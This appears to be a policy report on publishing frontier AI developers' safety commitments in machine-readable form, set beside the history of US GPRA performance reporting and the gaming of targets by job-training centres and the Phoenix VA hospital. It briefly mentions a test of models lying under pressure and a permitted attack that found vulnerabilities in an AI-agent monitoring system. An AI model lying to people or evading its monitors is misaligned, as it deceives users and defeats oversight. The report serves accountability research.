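# Machine-readable safety commitments and progress reports for frontier AI developers

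## What AI developers publish about safety, and what a machine-readable format adds

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many publish safety commitments, in which they promise to run certain tests, add certain safeguards or hold a model back under certain conditions. Later they publish results. Most of this appears as prose in PDFs and web pages. To check whether a company kept a promise, a reader has to find the promise in one document and the result in another, then judge whether the two match.

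A commitment is machine-readable when software can identify who promised what, and by when, without interpreting prose. AI developers could report their safety plans and results this way, as US government agencies, listed companies and clinical trial sponsors already do with some of theirs.

### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to adding protection. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight give conditions for halting its development.

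In a system card, a developer reports what a particular model can do, how it performed in safety tests and what safeguards it has. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists six kinds of developer documentation, including data sheets, model cards and system cards. It also notes that President Biden's executive order on AI required reports from developers without prescribing their form.

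A periodic risk report covers a span of time and often several models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, reports that Anthropic's framework has provided for one every three to six months since February 2026. Some periodic reports are not published. For example, large developers in California must send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to a state office, by default every three months (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

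These documents should build on one another, as a commitment xAI made in December 2025 illustrates. The company committed to deploying a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Readers can compare that limit with the model's score in the system card. xAI could then state in a periodic risk report whether every model it used during the period stayed within the limit and, if not, what it did in response.

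Few commitments are that easy to check. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". To show whether OpenAI kept that commitment, a system card would have to state whether the model reached High, which safeguards OpenAI added and why OpenAI thought them sufficient, which a single number can't convey.

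### From one voluntary policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

A few days later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary pledges at a summit in Seoul. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure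 would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. According to a note on definitions, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not settle who should be able to assess this or what format they would publish in.

The French summit took place in February 2025, and the deadline had an effect. Seven of the twelve companies in Zhu's list published their first framework, or a draft of it, that month: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, bringing the total to twenty. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six had published neither.

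Some developers are now legally required to publish safety information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to do the same. New York and Illinois have followed California's model. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes that model, companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify what they disclose.

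The number of companies publishing safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but it did not rise with the new laws. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and told four of them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full framework. Z.ai has come closest. In November 2026, it and the social enterprise Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which offers guidance to everyone who releases models for free download. The document does not bind Z.ai to anything, so the count at the end of 2026 remains twelve.

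On 3 December 2026 the White House published the newest commitments in a post on X, which set out deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five of them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee. Across the six companies, these five items make thirty commitments, which someone will have to track by hand.

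### One sentence in three forms

An invented example from outside AI shows what a machine-readable format changes. A town council announces:

> Ashby Town Council will resurface Mill Lane by 30 June 2027 for no more than £40,000.

Any resident understands this. To a simple program it is a string of characters, and nothing marks the date as a deadline rather than the day of a meeting. The council could also put the promise in a table:

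| Body | Work | Place | Due | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby Town Council | Resurfacing | Mill Lane | 30 June 2027 | £40,000 |

Now a program can sort the council's promises by date. It will struggle to combine them with those of the next town, where the same column might have the heading "Completion" and the date might read 30/6/27. A record with named fields, in a format that both towns share, removes that obstacle:

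```
id:            ashby-2027-014
body:          Ashby Town Council
work:          road.resurface
place:         Mill Lane
due:           2027-06-30
maximum_cost:  40000 GBP
status:        planned
```

A record's *schema* is the set of rules for which fields it must have and what each field may contain. Ashby's schema might require a due date in year-month-day order and allow only "planned", "under way", "complete" or "abandoned" as a status. *Validation* is the automatic checking of a record against its schema. Software would reject a record if its date field contained "summer 2027" or was empty.

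A *taxonomy* is a shared dictionary of defined labels for organizations that report to choose from. In this one, `road.resurface` might mean replacing the top layer of the whole carriageway rather than filling holes. The label in the record is a *tag*, which ties the fact to that definition. The *identifier*, `ashby-2027-014`, belongs only to this promise and stays the same if the council rewords the promise or moves the deadline. When the council later reports on the work, it can cite the identifier so that software can match the result to the promise without comparing their wording.

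Stan points out that the White House commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A reader can easily miss this omission in prose, but a schema with a required completion date would expose it, because a record without the date would fail validation.

The taxonomy is the harder part. In the versions METR compared, most of the twelve companies set a threshold for help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons, but the thresholds differed. Anthropic's concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's concerned help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's concerned "low to medium resourced actors" and the additional harm to expect from them. A single tag for all three would hide these differences, but with a separate tag for each, readers would still have to compare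 the thresholds themselves.

Labels made for one kind of document can also mislead when applied to another. AGORA's record of the Seoul commitments carries the status "proposed" and a warning that the document "is not yet enacted". Those labels suit a bill, but voluntary pledges are never enacted. A program that filtered the database for measures in effect would therefore miss the commitments, even though sixteen organisations had already accepted them.

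### Why a searchable PDF is not structured data

Most frameworks are searchable PDFs, but a keyword search doesn't reliably find a company's thresholds. A search for "threshold" returns every sentence with that word in it, whether the company is setting a threshold, explaining the idea or withdrawing one. It also misses any threshold that the company calls a "level" or a "tier".

Software can miss a word in a PDF because the format mainly records where characters sit on a page. Text that looks right on screen can come out damaged when extracted. In Zhu's collection, the first version of Microsoft's framework yielded "thresh" for "threshold" and "lor" for "low or". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contained one claim twice because a duplicate run of text lay on top of the original, so a program counting claims would have counted one too many.

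The version label on a PDF doesn't reliably identify its text either. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also called version 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way, most with trivial changes. To distinguish different texts with the same label, Zhu gave every file a hash, a short code computed from its contents.

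Prose takes considerable work to analyse. To find out what had changed between twelve pairs of framework versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments from the older text to the newer one, using a language model for the first pass. Language models make this kind of reading much less work, which is the best reason to doubt that developers need to publish structured records. But the study also shows where the models' reading becomes unreliable. Two further models checked a sample of fifty commitments, and they agreed almost perfectly with the final coding about whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement fell to about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all.

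With stable identifiers, software could list every commitment whose wording or terms had changed, and people would only have to judge how much each change mattered. When an outsider extracts a commitment from prose, the company can also reply that it never meant the sentence as a promise, which it can't do if it filled in the record itself.

### Format checks and substantive verification

On 25 June 2027 Ashby Town Council publishes a second record. It cites `ashby-2027-014` and gives the status as complete, the completion date as 24 June and the cost as £38,500. No work has been done on Mill Lane, but the record passes validation because every compulsory field is filled in, the date is before the deadline and the cost is below the maximum.

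The record has passed a *format check*, in which software tests whether a record is present, complete, on time and consistent with other records. It would fail *substantive verification*, in which someone with access to the evidence checks whether the record is true. In Ashby, anyone can do this by walking down Mill Lane. But a frontier developer runs its safety tests on its own computers, often on unreleased models, and chooses what outsiders see.

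The same divide appears in existing assessments of AI companies. To rate how companies had kept the Seoul pledges, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed whether each had published a framework and put it into practice. Anyone can confirm publication online, but for the rating "substantially implemented", the institute relied on the company's own answer to a survey.

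Substantive verification takes access, skill and time. In March 2026 a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, with the company's permission, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. No check of a published record could have found them.

Format checks can still catch some false records by finding contradictions between them. If one record reports paving work but Ashby's accounts show no payment to a paving contractor, software can flag the mismatch. This works best when different people write the two records. A company that writes its own framework, system card and risk report can easily keep all three consistent, but it would be harder to make a false claim agree with an auditor's separate record.

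The value of a structured format therefore depends on what happened where people tried one, including what outsiders could check that they couldn't before and how those reporting responded. Ashby might mend its roads on time. It might instead game the measure by spreading a thin coat of tar over Mill Lane and tagging the job as resurfacing. Or it might promise less, announcing next year that it will maintain local roads as resources allow.

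The safety commitments that AI developers publish in prose have already been getting vaguer. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement about acceptable risk. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially ("e.g. 2x") from its 2020–2024 rates, but the later version gives no figure and refers only to "historical rates". Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers were not using a machine-readable format, so it cannot have caused these changes, but a format that made missed targets easier to spot would give them one more reason to avoid setting any.

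## The Government Performance and Results Act: goals, reports and gaming in US agencies

The Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), which Congress passed in 1993, requires US government agencies to publish goals, set measurable targets and report on the results every year. Agencies therefore have less freedom than AI developers to avoid setting targets. Congress first required machine-readable plans when it amended the Act in 2010, so the early years provide evidence about targets and public reporting but not about data formats.

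### From strategic plan to annual report

An agency begins with a strategic plan, which sets out the results it wants to achieve for the public over several years and how it will measure them. It updates this plan every three to five years. Each year it also publishes a performance plan with targets for the coming year. When the year ends, it publishes a performance report that compares the results with the targets and explains how it intends to improve.

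Suppose a road safety agency sets a goal in its strategic plan of reducing deaths on rural roads. Its performance plan might set a target of no more than 900 deaths next year, and its performance report might then show that there were 940. The number of deaths is an *outcome*, a result that matters to the public. The number of crash barriers the agency installed is an *output*, something it produces to help achieve that result. The Act requires indicators of both. Outputs are easier for an agency to control, but it can install every barrier it promised without preventing any deaths.

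An agency that misses a target has to explain why and say what it will do about it. The Act sets no fine and no automatic budget cut, so any further consequence depends on who reads the report. Congress intended the reports for managers inside the agencies and for its own members when they decided on budgets.

Members of Congress showed little interest in performance results. Ellig (2010), in *Ten Years of Results from the Results Act*, cites the political scientist Donald Moynihan, who searched 3,257 pages of appropriations bills, conference reports and hearings. He found 47 references to what a programme had achieved, only nine of which included a figure. When the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) organised its 2005 budget request around performance goals, the House Appropriations Committee called this a "wasteful practice". Committee staff complained that such budgets left out information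 they used, such as workloads and unit costs.

The George W. Bush administration tried to tie funding more closely to results. Between 2003 and 2008 the president's budget office graded about a thousand programmes with a questionnaire, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). For fiscal year 2006 Congress cut 79% of the programmes with the lowest grade, close to the 86% the president had proposed. The next year it cut only 30% of them and increased funding for another 30%. Ellig found little evidence that Congress had considered the grades in either year.

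### Better reports, but little evidence of better management

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the annual reports of 24 agencies for fiscal years 1999 to 2008. These agencies accounted for more than 95% of federal spending. The researchers scored each report from 1 to 5 on each of twelve criteria, such as whether its goals described outcomes and whether the agency explained its failures. The average total rose about 15%, from 31.3 points out of 60 to 36.1.

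Ellig, who worked on the project, puts the real improvement at about 75%, to allow for the researchers raising their standards as reporting got better. They regraded the four best reports from 1999 by the standards of 2008, and the scores fell by a third on average. Ellig then assumed that all the other 1999 reports would also have lost a third. That is a lot to infer from four reports, whose own gains were all below 75%, ranging from 9% at USAID, the foreign aid agency, to 74% at VA.

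The researchers graded disclosure rather than results, so an agency could fail at its job and still score well by reporting the failure clearly. By the end of the project, about half of the agencies were asking the researchers for detailed advice each year, and Ellig accepts that some of the improvement was gaming.

Surveys by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar pattern among federal managers. The share who said they had outcome measures for their programmes to a great or very great extent rose from 32% in 1997 to 49% in 2007. Over the same period, the share who used performance information to allocate resources rose only from 45% to 50%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

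Moynihan and Lavertu (2012), in *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?*, tested whether GPRA itself had changed how managers worked by comparing managers who had taken part in its procedures with managers who had not. They used GAO's 2000 survey, in which 53% of respondents had taken part in those procedures, and made the same comparison for PART with the 2007 survey. They controlled for other differences between the managers, including agency, seniority and how hard their work was to measure.

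Moynihan and Lavertu distinguish *purposeful* use of performance data, such as moving money or changing how staff work, from *passive* use, in which managers only revise the goals and measures. Managers who had taken part in either reform reported more passive use. For example, the share who used data to refine their measures was 12.5 percentage points higher among managers involved in PART. Involvement had some effect on how managers set priorities and changed work processes, but generally none on how they allocated money or managed staff. Moynihan and Lavertu suggest this is because Congress and the budget office could easily see whether an agency had revised its measures, but not whether a manager had looked at the data before making a decision.

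Ellig (2009), in *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same surveys by comparing whole agencies. In agencies with higher Mercatus scores, more managers had each of the five kinds of measure that GAO asked about, and more used performance data for six of nine purposes, including allocating resources. A score ten points higher was associated with an increase of about 6.5 percentage points in the share of managers who used performance data to allocate resources.

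Ellig had only 46 observations and more than a dozen other factors to control for. A well-run agency might also write good reports and use its data without the reports causing the use. Moynihan and Lavertu's comparison between colleagues, however, would miss any effect GPRA had on an entire agency, because managers who never touched the paperwork would have changed too. Both studies rely on what managers said about themselves, and GAO did not ask whether programmes worked better as a result. There is good evidence that the Act produced more measures and clearer reports, but much weaker evidence that managers acted on them. These studies don't show whether the public got better services.

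### Ways to game a target

Gaming means improving a reported measure without improving the thing it stands for. The simplest way is to choose a target that the agency expects to meet anyway. *Setting the Standards* (Courty, Heinrich and Marschke, 2011) explains that overseers find this hard to prevent because the agency usually knows much more than they do about what a competent agency can achieve with normal effort, which is ideally where they would set the target. If they set it too low, they reward the agency for nothing, and if they set it too high, staff may give up or look for unproductive ways to raise the figure.

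In 2013, the director of the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, had a goal of seeing more than 40% of new primary care patients within 14 days, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). The target required little improvement, since the figure was already 36.7%, and the hospital system could meet it even if more than half of new patients waited longer than 14 days. This wasn't necessarily gaming, because the director had chosen the measure to match regional and national ones.

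An agency can also drop a goal or measure. In fiscal year 2006 the State Department and USAID had strategic goals that named many specific outcomes. Ellig reports that a year later the goals read more like a statement of principles, and the Mercatus researchers could find no performance goals for either agency. Readers could no longer tell whether the agencies had succeeded, though nothing shows that the agencies were hiding poor results. Readers later lost the means to judge xAI's limit on dishonesty in the same way.

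Another way to game a target is to choose easy cases, which economists call cream-skimming. Centres in a federal job-training programme had to show that trainees had jobs when they left, and they could do this by enrolling people who already had jobs. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) found that between a quarter and a third of a sample of 6,500 adults were in work when they started training. Many of those were in the same job when they finished.

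The same centres also changed the date on which they counted a result, and staff at the Phoenix hospital falsified records. In both cases, the people who reported the figures knew far more about how to change them than the officials who had designed the measures did.

### Job training: new rules and new gaming

The job-training programme had performance measures before GPRA existed. The Department of Labor tested them under an earlier programme and tied funding to them under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. These measures later became a prototype for the Clinton administration's plans to make all of government more accountable. More than 620 local centres ran the training, and those that beat their targets received modest budget increases.

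Congress wanted the programme to raise the earnings of poor people. For a single trainee, leaving aside the cost of training, the benefit is:

```
benefit = earnings from the start of training onwards
          - earnings over the same period without training
```

No one can observe what a trainee would have earned without training. Researchers can estimate it by admitting some applicants at random and turning others away, but an experiment of this kind at just 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. The department chose a cheaper substitute:

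```
employment rate = people in work on the day their case closed
                  / all people whose cases closed that year
```

This measure was weak because each centre decided when to close a case, and an unemployed trainee whose case was still open did not count as a failure. Under the earlier programme, some centres had kept people enrolled for two or three years after the last contact with them.

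The department responded by requiring centres to close a case once the trainee had gone 90 days without training. Courty and Marschke found that centres chose when to close cases within those 90 days. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre typically closed the case at once, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise it waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had been required to report them as of the day training ended.

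Some of that waiting could have been innocent, since it gave staff time to help people find work. But the centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to explain that way. Suppose a centre with a target of 64% has closed 100 cases, 65 of them for trainees who found jobs, and has five unemployed trainees whose cases are still open. If it closes those five now, its rate falls to 65 out of 105, or 62%, and it loses the award, so it does better to hold them until next year. If 80 of the 100 had jobs, the centre could close all five, finish at 76% and start the new year without them. A centre with no hope of reaching 64% would also do best to close them now.

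Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the centres' records. The centres that managed the dates most also produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. The economists attribute this to the staff time and money that went into managing the dates instead of training.

In 1990 the department stopped judging centres on the closing date and looked instead at employment and earnings over the following three months. It also dropped a measure of cost per employed trainee, because the measure had discouraged longer training. Companies that sold expensive classroom courses had lobbied for dropping the cost measure, and this may have influenced the decision.

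The centres adapted again. In a 1994 telephone survey, nine of eleven administrators said that case managers had begun tracking people until the three months ended. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during those months, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. One rang its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. All the centres said they offered no job placement or counselling after the third month. The survey was small and most respondents answered from memory. The help may also have done some people lasting good, but its timing matched the period the measure covered.

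A new law in 1998 brought another revision. From 2000 the department followed people for six months, asked them and their employers whether they were satisfied, and compared earnings before and after training. The earnings comparison should make it less attractive to enrol people who would have done well anyway. But people's earnings tend to dip just before they sign up for training, so many would earn more a year later even if the training were useless.

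### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix. VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had already begun to investigate and published interim findings in May. For these, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), investigators checked a random sample of 226 new primary care patients from fiscal year 2013:

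| | VA's data | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for first appointment | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

At least a quarter of these patients had received other care at the hospital, for example in the emergency department. The delay was therefore less dangerous for them, but the reported waits were still wrong.

For new patients, VA counted the wait from the day a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Staff often delayed both steps by printing out the patient's details and keeping the sheets in a desk for days or weeks, so the official wait started late. One scheduler had about 200 of these sheets. Staff destroyed the sheets after entering the names, so investigators could not find out who the patients were or how long they had waited.

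For existing patients, VA measured the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to come in. The VA Office of Inspector General found that 30 of 40 schedulers and supervisors had used the provider's availability or the next free appointment instead. If a patient asked for 1 March and the first free slot was 20 April, the scheduler entered 20 April as the desired date, and the recorded wait was zero. VA's data showed a wait of zero days for 66% of appointments for existing patients. Eleven staff members also said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to. They did this by booking the same slot again with a later desired date.

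The 14-day goal was in employees' performance contracts, and doctors' pay depended partly on a related measure of how soon they had free appointments. The director received an $8,495 bonus after claiming dramatic improvements in access. VA later withdrew the bonus and removed the goal from the contracts.

By August 2014, investigators had found over 3,500 veterans waiting for appointments in Phoenix who were not on the official list. The investigators reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. The problem went well beyond Phoenix, and the inspector general opened investigations at 93 VA sites.

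It is not clear that this was a failure of GPRA, because the 14-day goal appears in staff contracts and the director's appraisal but may not have been a target in VA's GPRA plan. Unreliable waiting-time data did affect VA's annual reporting, though. By 2007 the VA Office of Inspector General had twice warned that the scheduling data were inaccurate and incomplete. VA still claimed high performance in its Performance and Accountability Reports, which combined its GPRA report with its accounts. The Mercatus researchers ranked VA's fiscal year 2008 report second out of 24.

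### What a format check could have caught

The false appointments in Phoenix would have passed a simple format check, since each had a valid date in every field. But software could have found contradictions between VA's records. One list had 1,138 newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment, but only 53 of them were on the electronic waiting list. A program that compared the names would have found the other 1,085. VA's national data also showed fewer than 300 people waiting in Phoenix when the hospital's own list had about 1,400.

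A log of changes would have revealed the appointments that staff had rebooked with a later desired date. The scheduling system could keep such a log, but no one had switched on all of its audit controls. No program could have found patients whose names were recorded only on paper.

Of the kinds of gaming described here, a format check reliably catches only dropped measures. For the others it can give a warning at most:

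| Kind of gaming | What software could find | What someone would still have to judge or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target | A target close to last year's result | How much better the agency could have done |
| Dropped measure | A measure in last year's plan but not in this year's | Whether the agency had a good reason |
| Easy cases | Trainees with the same job before and after, if the record includes both | Whether training helped the others |
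| Shifted date | Cases open for too long, or many closures on day 90 | Whether the extra time helped the trainee |
| Falsified record | Lists that disagree, or too many waits of zero days | When the patient really wanted to come in |

### The case for keeping targets

Critics of targets can point to harms from gaming beyond distorted figures. Gaming uses up money and staff time, as it seems to have done in job training, and in Phoenix it hid patients who needed care. It can also spoil a measure that used to work. The training centres with the highest employment rates may well be the best ones before anyone rewards those rates. Courty and Marschke argue that once money is at stake, the top scores may go to the centres that are best at choosing dates. They conclude that no one can tell how easy a measure is to game until people have tried.

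The economists do not conclude that governments should give up on targets. Over about twenty years, the Department of Labor noticed how centres were gaming its measures and made the measures harder to game. This was slow and cost money, and the economists accept that some of the changes may have had other causes. But a careful experiment takes years, and officials have to decide on next year's budget in the meantime. Despite their disappointing results, Moynihan and Lavertu also allow that each reform may have moved agencies towards paying more attention to performance.

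Abolishing a target doesn't solve the problem it was meant to address. In fiscal year 2012, before the Phoenix director launched the campaign to cut waiting times, 2,700 new patients were already waiting for care. When the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took the 14-day goal out of staff contracts, it removed a reason to falsify records but did not give any of the patients an appointment. In a separate effort to do that, VA had contacted more than 266,000 veterans nationwide by mid-August 2014.

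Courty and Marschke suggest that the Department of Labor could keep its employment target but make it harder to game by checking whether former trainees were in work on a random date within a long period, much as tax authorities choose at random whose returns to audit. A centre that did not know the date would have to help people stay in work throughout the period.

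## The 2010 requirement that US agencies publish plans in machine-readable form

By 2010, US agencies had been publishing goals and results under GPRA for more than a decade. Section 10 of the *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010* required each agency, from fiscal year 2012, to produce its plans and reports "in searchable, machine-readable formats" and make them available on a central government website. Agencies also had to stop paying to print them for outside readers other than Congress.

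Section 10 does not define "machine-readable", name a format or set a penalty. Congress left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had until June 2012 to issue guidance.

The official text of the Act is a good example of a machine-readable document. The government publishes it in XML, a format in which labels in angle brackets mark where each item begins and ends. Every section and paragraph has its own label and identifier, so a program can fetch section 10 without interpreting the rest.

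### What OMB told agencies to do

OMB instructs agencies through Circular A-11, its guide to preparing budgets and plans. In the current edition, OMB's *Overview* (2025) says that word-processor files, web pages and PDFs "typically are difficult for machines to interpret" without extra structure. By OMB's definition, an ordinary PDF therefore does not meet the requirement in section 10.

OMB had nevertheless told small agencies, in *Performance.gov and Public Reporting* (2016), to publish their plans and reports as PDFs and email a link for the central site, Performance.gov. Large agencies entered some content into an online portal that supplied the site with data, and put the rest in a PDF.

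OMB told agencies to put their mission statements and strategic goals in the portal. Their next steps on each strategic objective, including milestones with planned completion dates, had to appear only in the PDF. Outsiders could therefore use software to retrieve an agency's goals, but not the dated steps they would need to check its progress.

In 2019, OMB's *Annual Performance Planning and Reporting* announced a pilot "to more fully implement" the requirement. A few agencies would produce parts of their plans and reports in machine-readable form, and OMB would use what it learned to set a timetable for all the others, starting with the 2022 budget. OMB's *Agency Performance Planning and Reporting* (2025) repeats the requirement but doesn't name a format or give a timetable. Under OMB's *Public Reporting and Agency Submission Timeline* (2025), each agency puts its documents on its own website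 and emails OMB a link, a procedure close to the one for small agencies in 2016.

### Strategy Markup Language

OMB could have named an existing format, Strategy Markup Language (StratML), which is a set of XML labels for plans and reports. Part 1 covers strategic plans, and Part 2 adds what performance plans and reports need, especially indicators with targets and results. *Machine-Readable Plans & Reports* (Ambur, 2021) lists the main elements and describes StratML as a voluntary international standard, ISO 17469-1, although that number belongs to Part 1.

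The examples below come from a StratML version of the annual performance report that GAO (2026) published for fiscal year 2025:

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The organisation's purpose | Supporting Congress and improving federal performance |
| Goal | A broad result | Americans' well-being and financial security |
| Objective | A narrower result that serves the goal | Meeting the health needs of an ageing population |
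| Stakeholder | Someone who does the work or benefits from it | Congress, as GAO's main client |
| Performance indicator | A measure, with its target and actual result | Testimonies to Congress: target 41, actual 14 |

StratML's labels don't quite match the law's. The Act's "performance goal" is an objective with indicators in StratML, while OMB uses "strategic objective" for a separate level above performance goals. Two people converting the same plan to StratML could easily put the same sentence under different labels.

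### One objective from GAO's 2025 report

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the Act does not apply to it. Owen Ambur, who chairs the StratML committee, produced the StratML version in February 2026 by having the AI model Claude extract the contents of GAO's PDF.

Under GAO's first goal, the file has an objective numbered 1.0 with three indicators. One of them counts how often GAO's senior executives testified to Congress. With most of the fields removed, the entry for 2025 looks like this:

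```
<PerformanceIndicator ValueChainStage="Output">
  <MeasurementDimension>Senior Executive Testimonies</MeasurementDimension>
  <MeasurementInstance>
    <TargetResult>
      <EndDate>2025-09-30</EndDate>
      <NumberOfUnits>41</NumberOfUnits>
    </TargetResult>
    <ActualResult>
      <EndDate>2025-09-30</EndDate>
      <NumberOfUnits>14</NumberOfUnits>
    </ActualResult>
  </MeasurementInstance>
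</PerformanceIndicator>
```

The first line classes the measure as an output. Each `MeasurementInstance` pairs one target with one result for the same period, so a program can calculate that GAO fell 27 testimonies short without working out which numbers belong together. Another field attributes the shortfall to congressional committees holding fewer hearings that year. The target looks ambitious next to the earlier results in the file, which show that GAO testified on this goal between 21 and 33 times a year from 2020 to 2024.

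The target for financial benefits, another of the three indicators, looks easy by comparison. In 2025, GAO aimed to save or recover $13.5 billion for the government and reported $42.8 billion, yet its target for 2026 is only $16 billion. Software could flag the 2026 target as suspiciously low, but a single change in Medicaid policy accounted for $15.7 billion of the 2025 result, and the benefits in 2022 and 2023 were $10.3 billion and $13.6 billion. Someone who knows GAO's work would have to judge whether $16 billion is too easy.

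The file also shows problems that can arise when a report is converted afterwards. GAO's three indicators apply to all ten objectives under the goal, but StratML attaches indicators to a single objective, so the conversion added an eleventh objective to hold them. Dozens of fields that should link an indicator to a related item contain only the word "PLACEHOLDER" and a number.

More seriously, some targets appear to have been based on the results. One target for 2025 is to "operationalize" GAO's Artificial Intelligence Council, and the reported result is that GAO did so, with the status "Completed". The accompanying description of GAO's aim mentions better foresight and planning but not the council. A program would count this as a promise kept, although nothing in the file shows that GAO made the promise in advance. To rule this out, an organisation would have to publish the target itself,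 with a date and an identifier, before it knew the result.

### What agencies did

Ambur has made the strongest claims that agencies ignored section 10, but he has a stake in the matter because he wants them to use StratML. StratML's *Detailed Content for Strategic Plans (SP), Annual Performance Plans (APP)* (2012) makes a narrower complaint about OMB. It argues that the content OMB asked for is "largely narrative" and satisfies section 10 "only in the broadest sense", because each separate idea should have its own element.

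OMB's guidance gives this some independent support, since OMB would not have needed a pilot in 2019 if agencies had already been complying fully. But "ignored" is too strong, because large agencies entered many of their goals in the portal. In December 2019, OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site's technology, also began letting visitors download the data behind Performance.gov's charts.

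GAO has reviewed how OMB and agencies carried out the Act, concentrating on whether the required information was available rather than on its format. Performance.gov opened in August 2011. Besides agencies' plans and annual reports, it was supposed to carry quarterly updates on two kinds of priority goal: those of single agencies, and cross-agency goals that several agencies share. GAO's *Performance.gov* (2016) found that 22 agencies had their own pages on the site and another 31 supplied only links. Two later reviews, GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) and GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026), show which problems remained:

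| Duty | Position in 2016 | Position in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how agencies ensure that data on their priority goals are reliable | None of the six agencies GAO examined met all five requirements | All six had carried out GAO's recommendations |
| Publish cross-agency goals and measure progress on them | The teams GAO examined had not set quarterly targets | OMB had not said which of its new goals were cross-agency goals |
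| List all federal programmes | OMB had posted PDFs in 2013 and not updated them | The list was still incomplete |
| Keep Performance.gov complete and current | Some required information was missing | OMB had barely updated the site since the change of administration |

By July 2025, GAO had made 114 recommendations about the Act, and 96 of them were closed. Agencies had carried out 51 of the 53 addressed to them, and the other two were also closed. The 18 still open were all addressed to OMB. In one of these, from August 2016, GAO asked OMB to make sure that Performance.gov contains everything the law requires.

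That recommendation was still open in June 2026. OMB had archived the previous administration's material and posted a new management agenda, but had made no other changes to the site. It did not answer the questions GAO sent in December 2025 and March 2026. GAO also found that OMB's guidance on annual strategic reviews, which Congress had required in 2024, fully covered only ten of the fifteen legal requirements.

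None of the 18 open recommendations is about the format of agencies' plans, so an agency could do everything GAO had asked of it and still publish its plan as an ordinary PDF.

### Why uptake was weak

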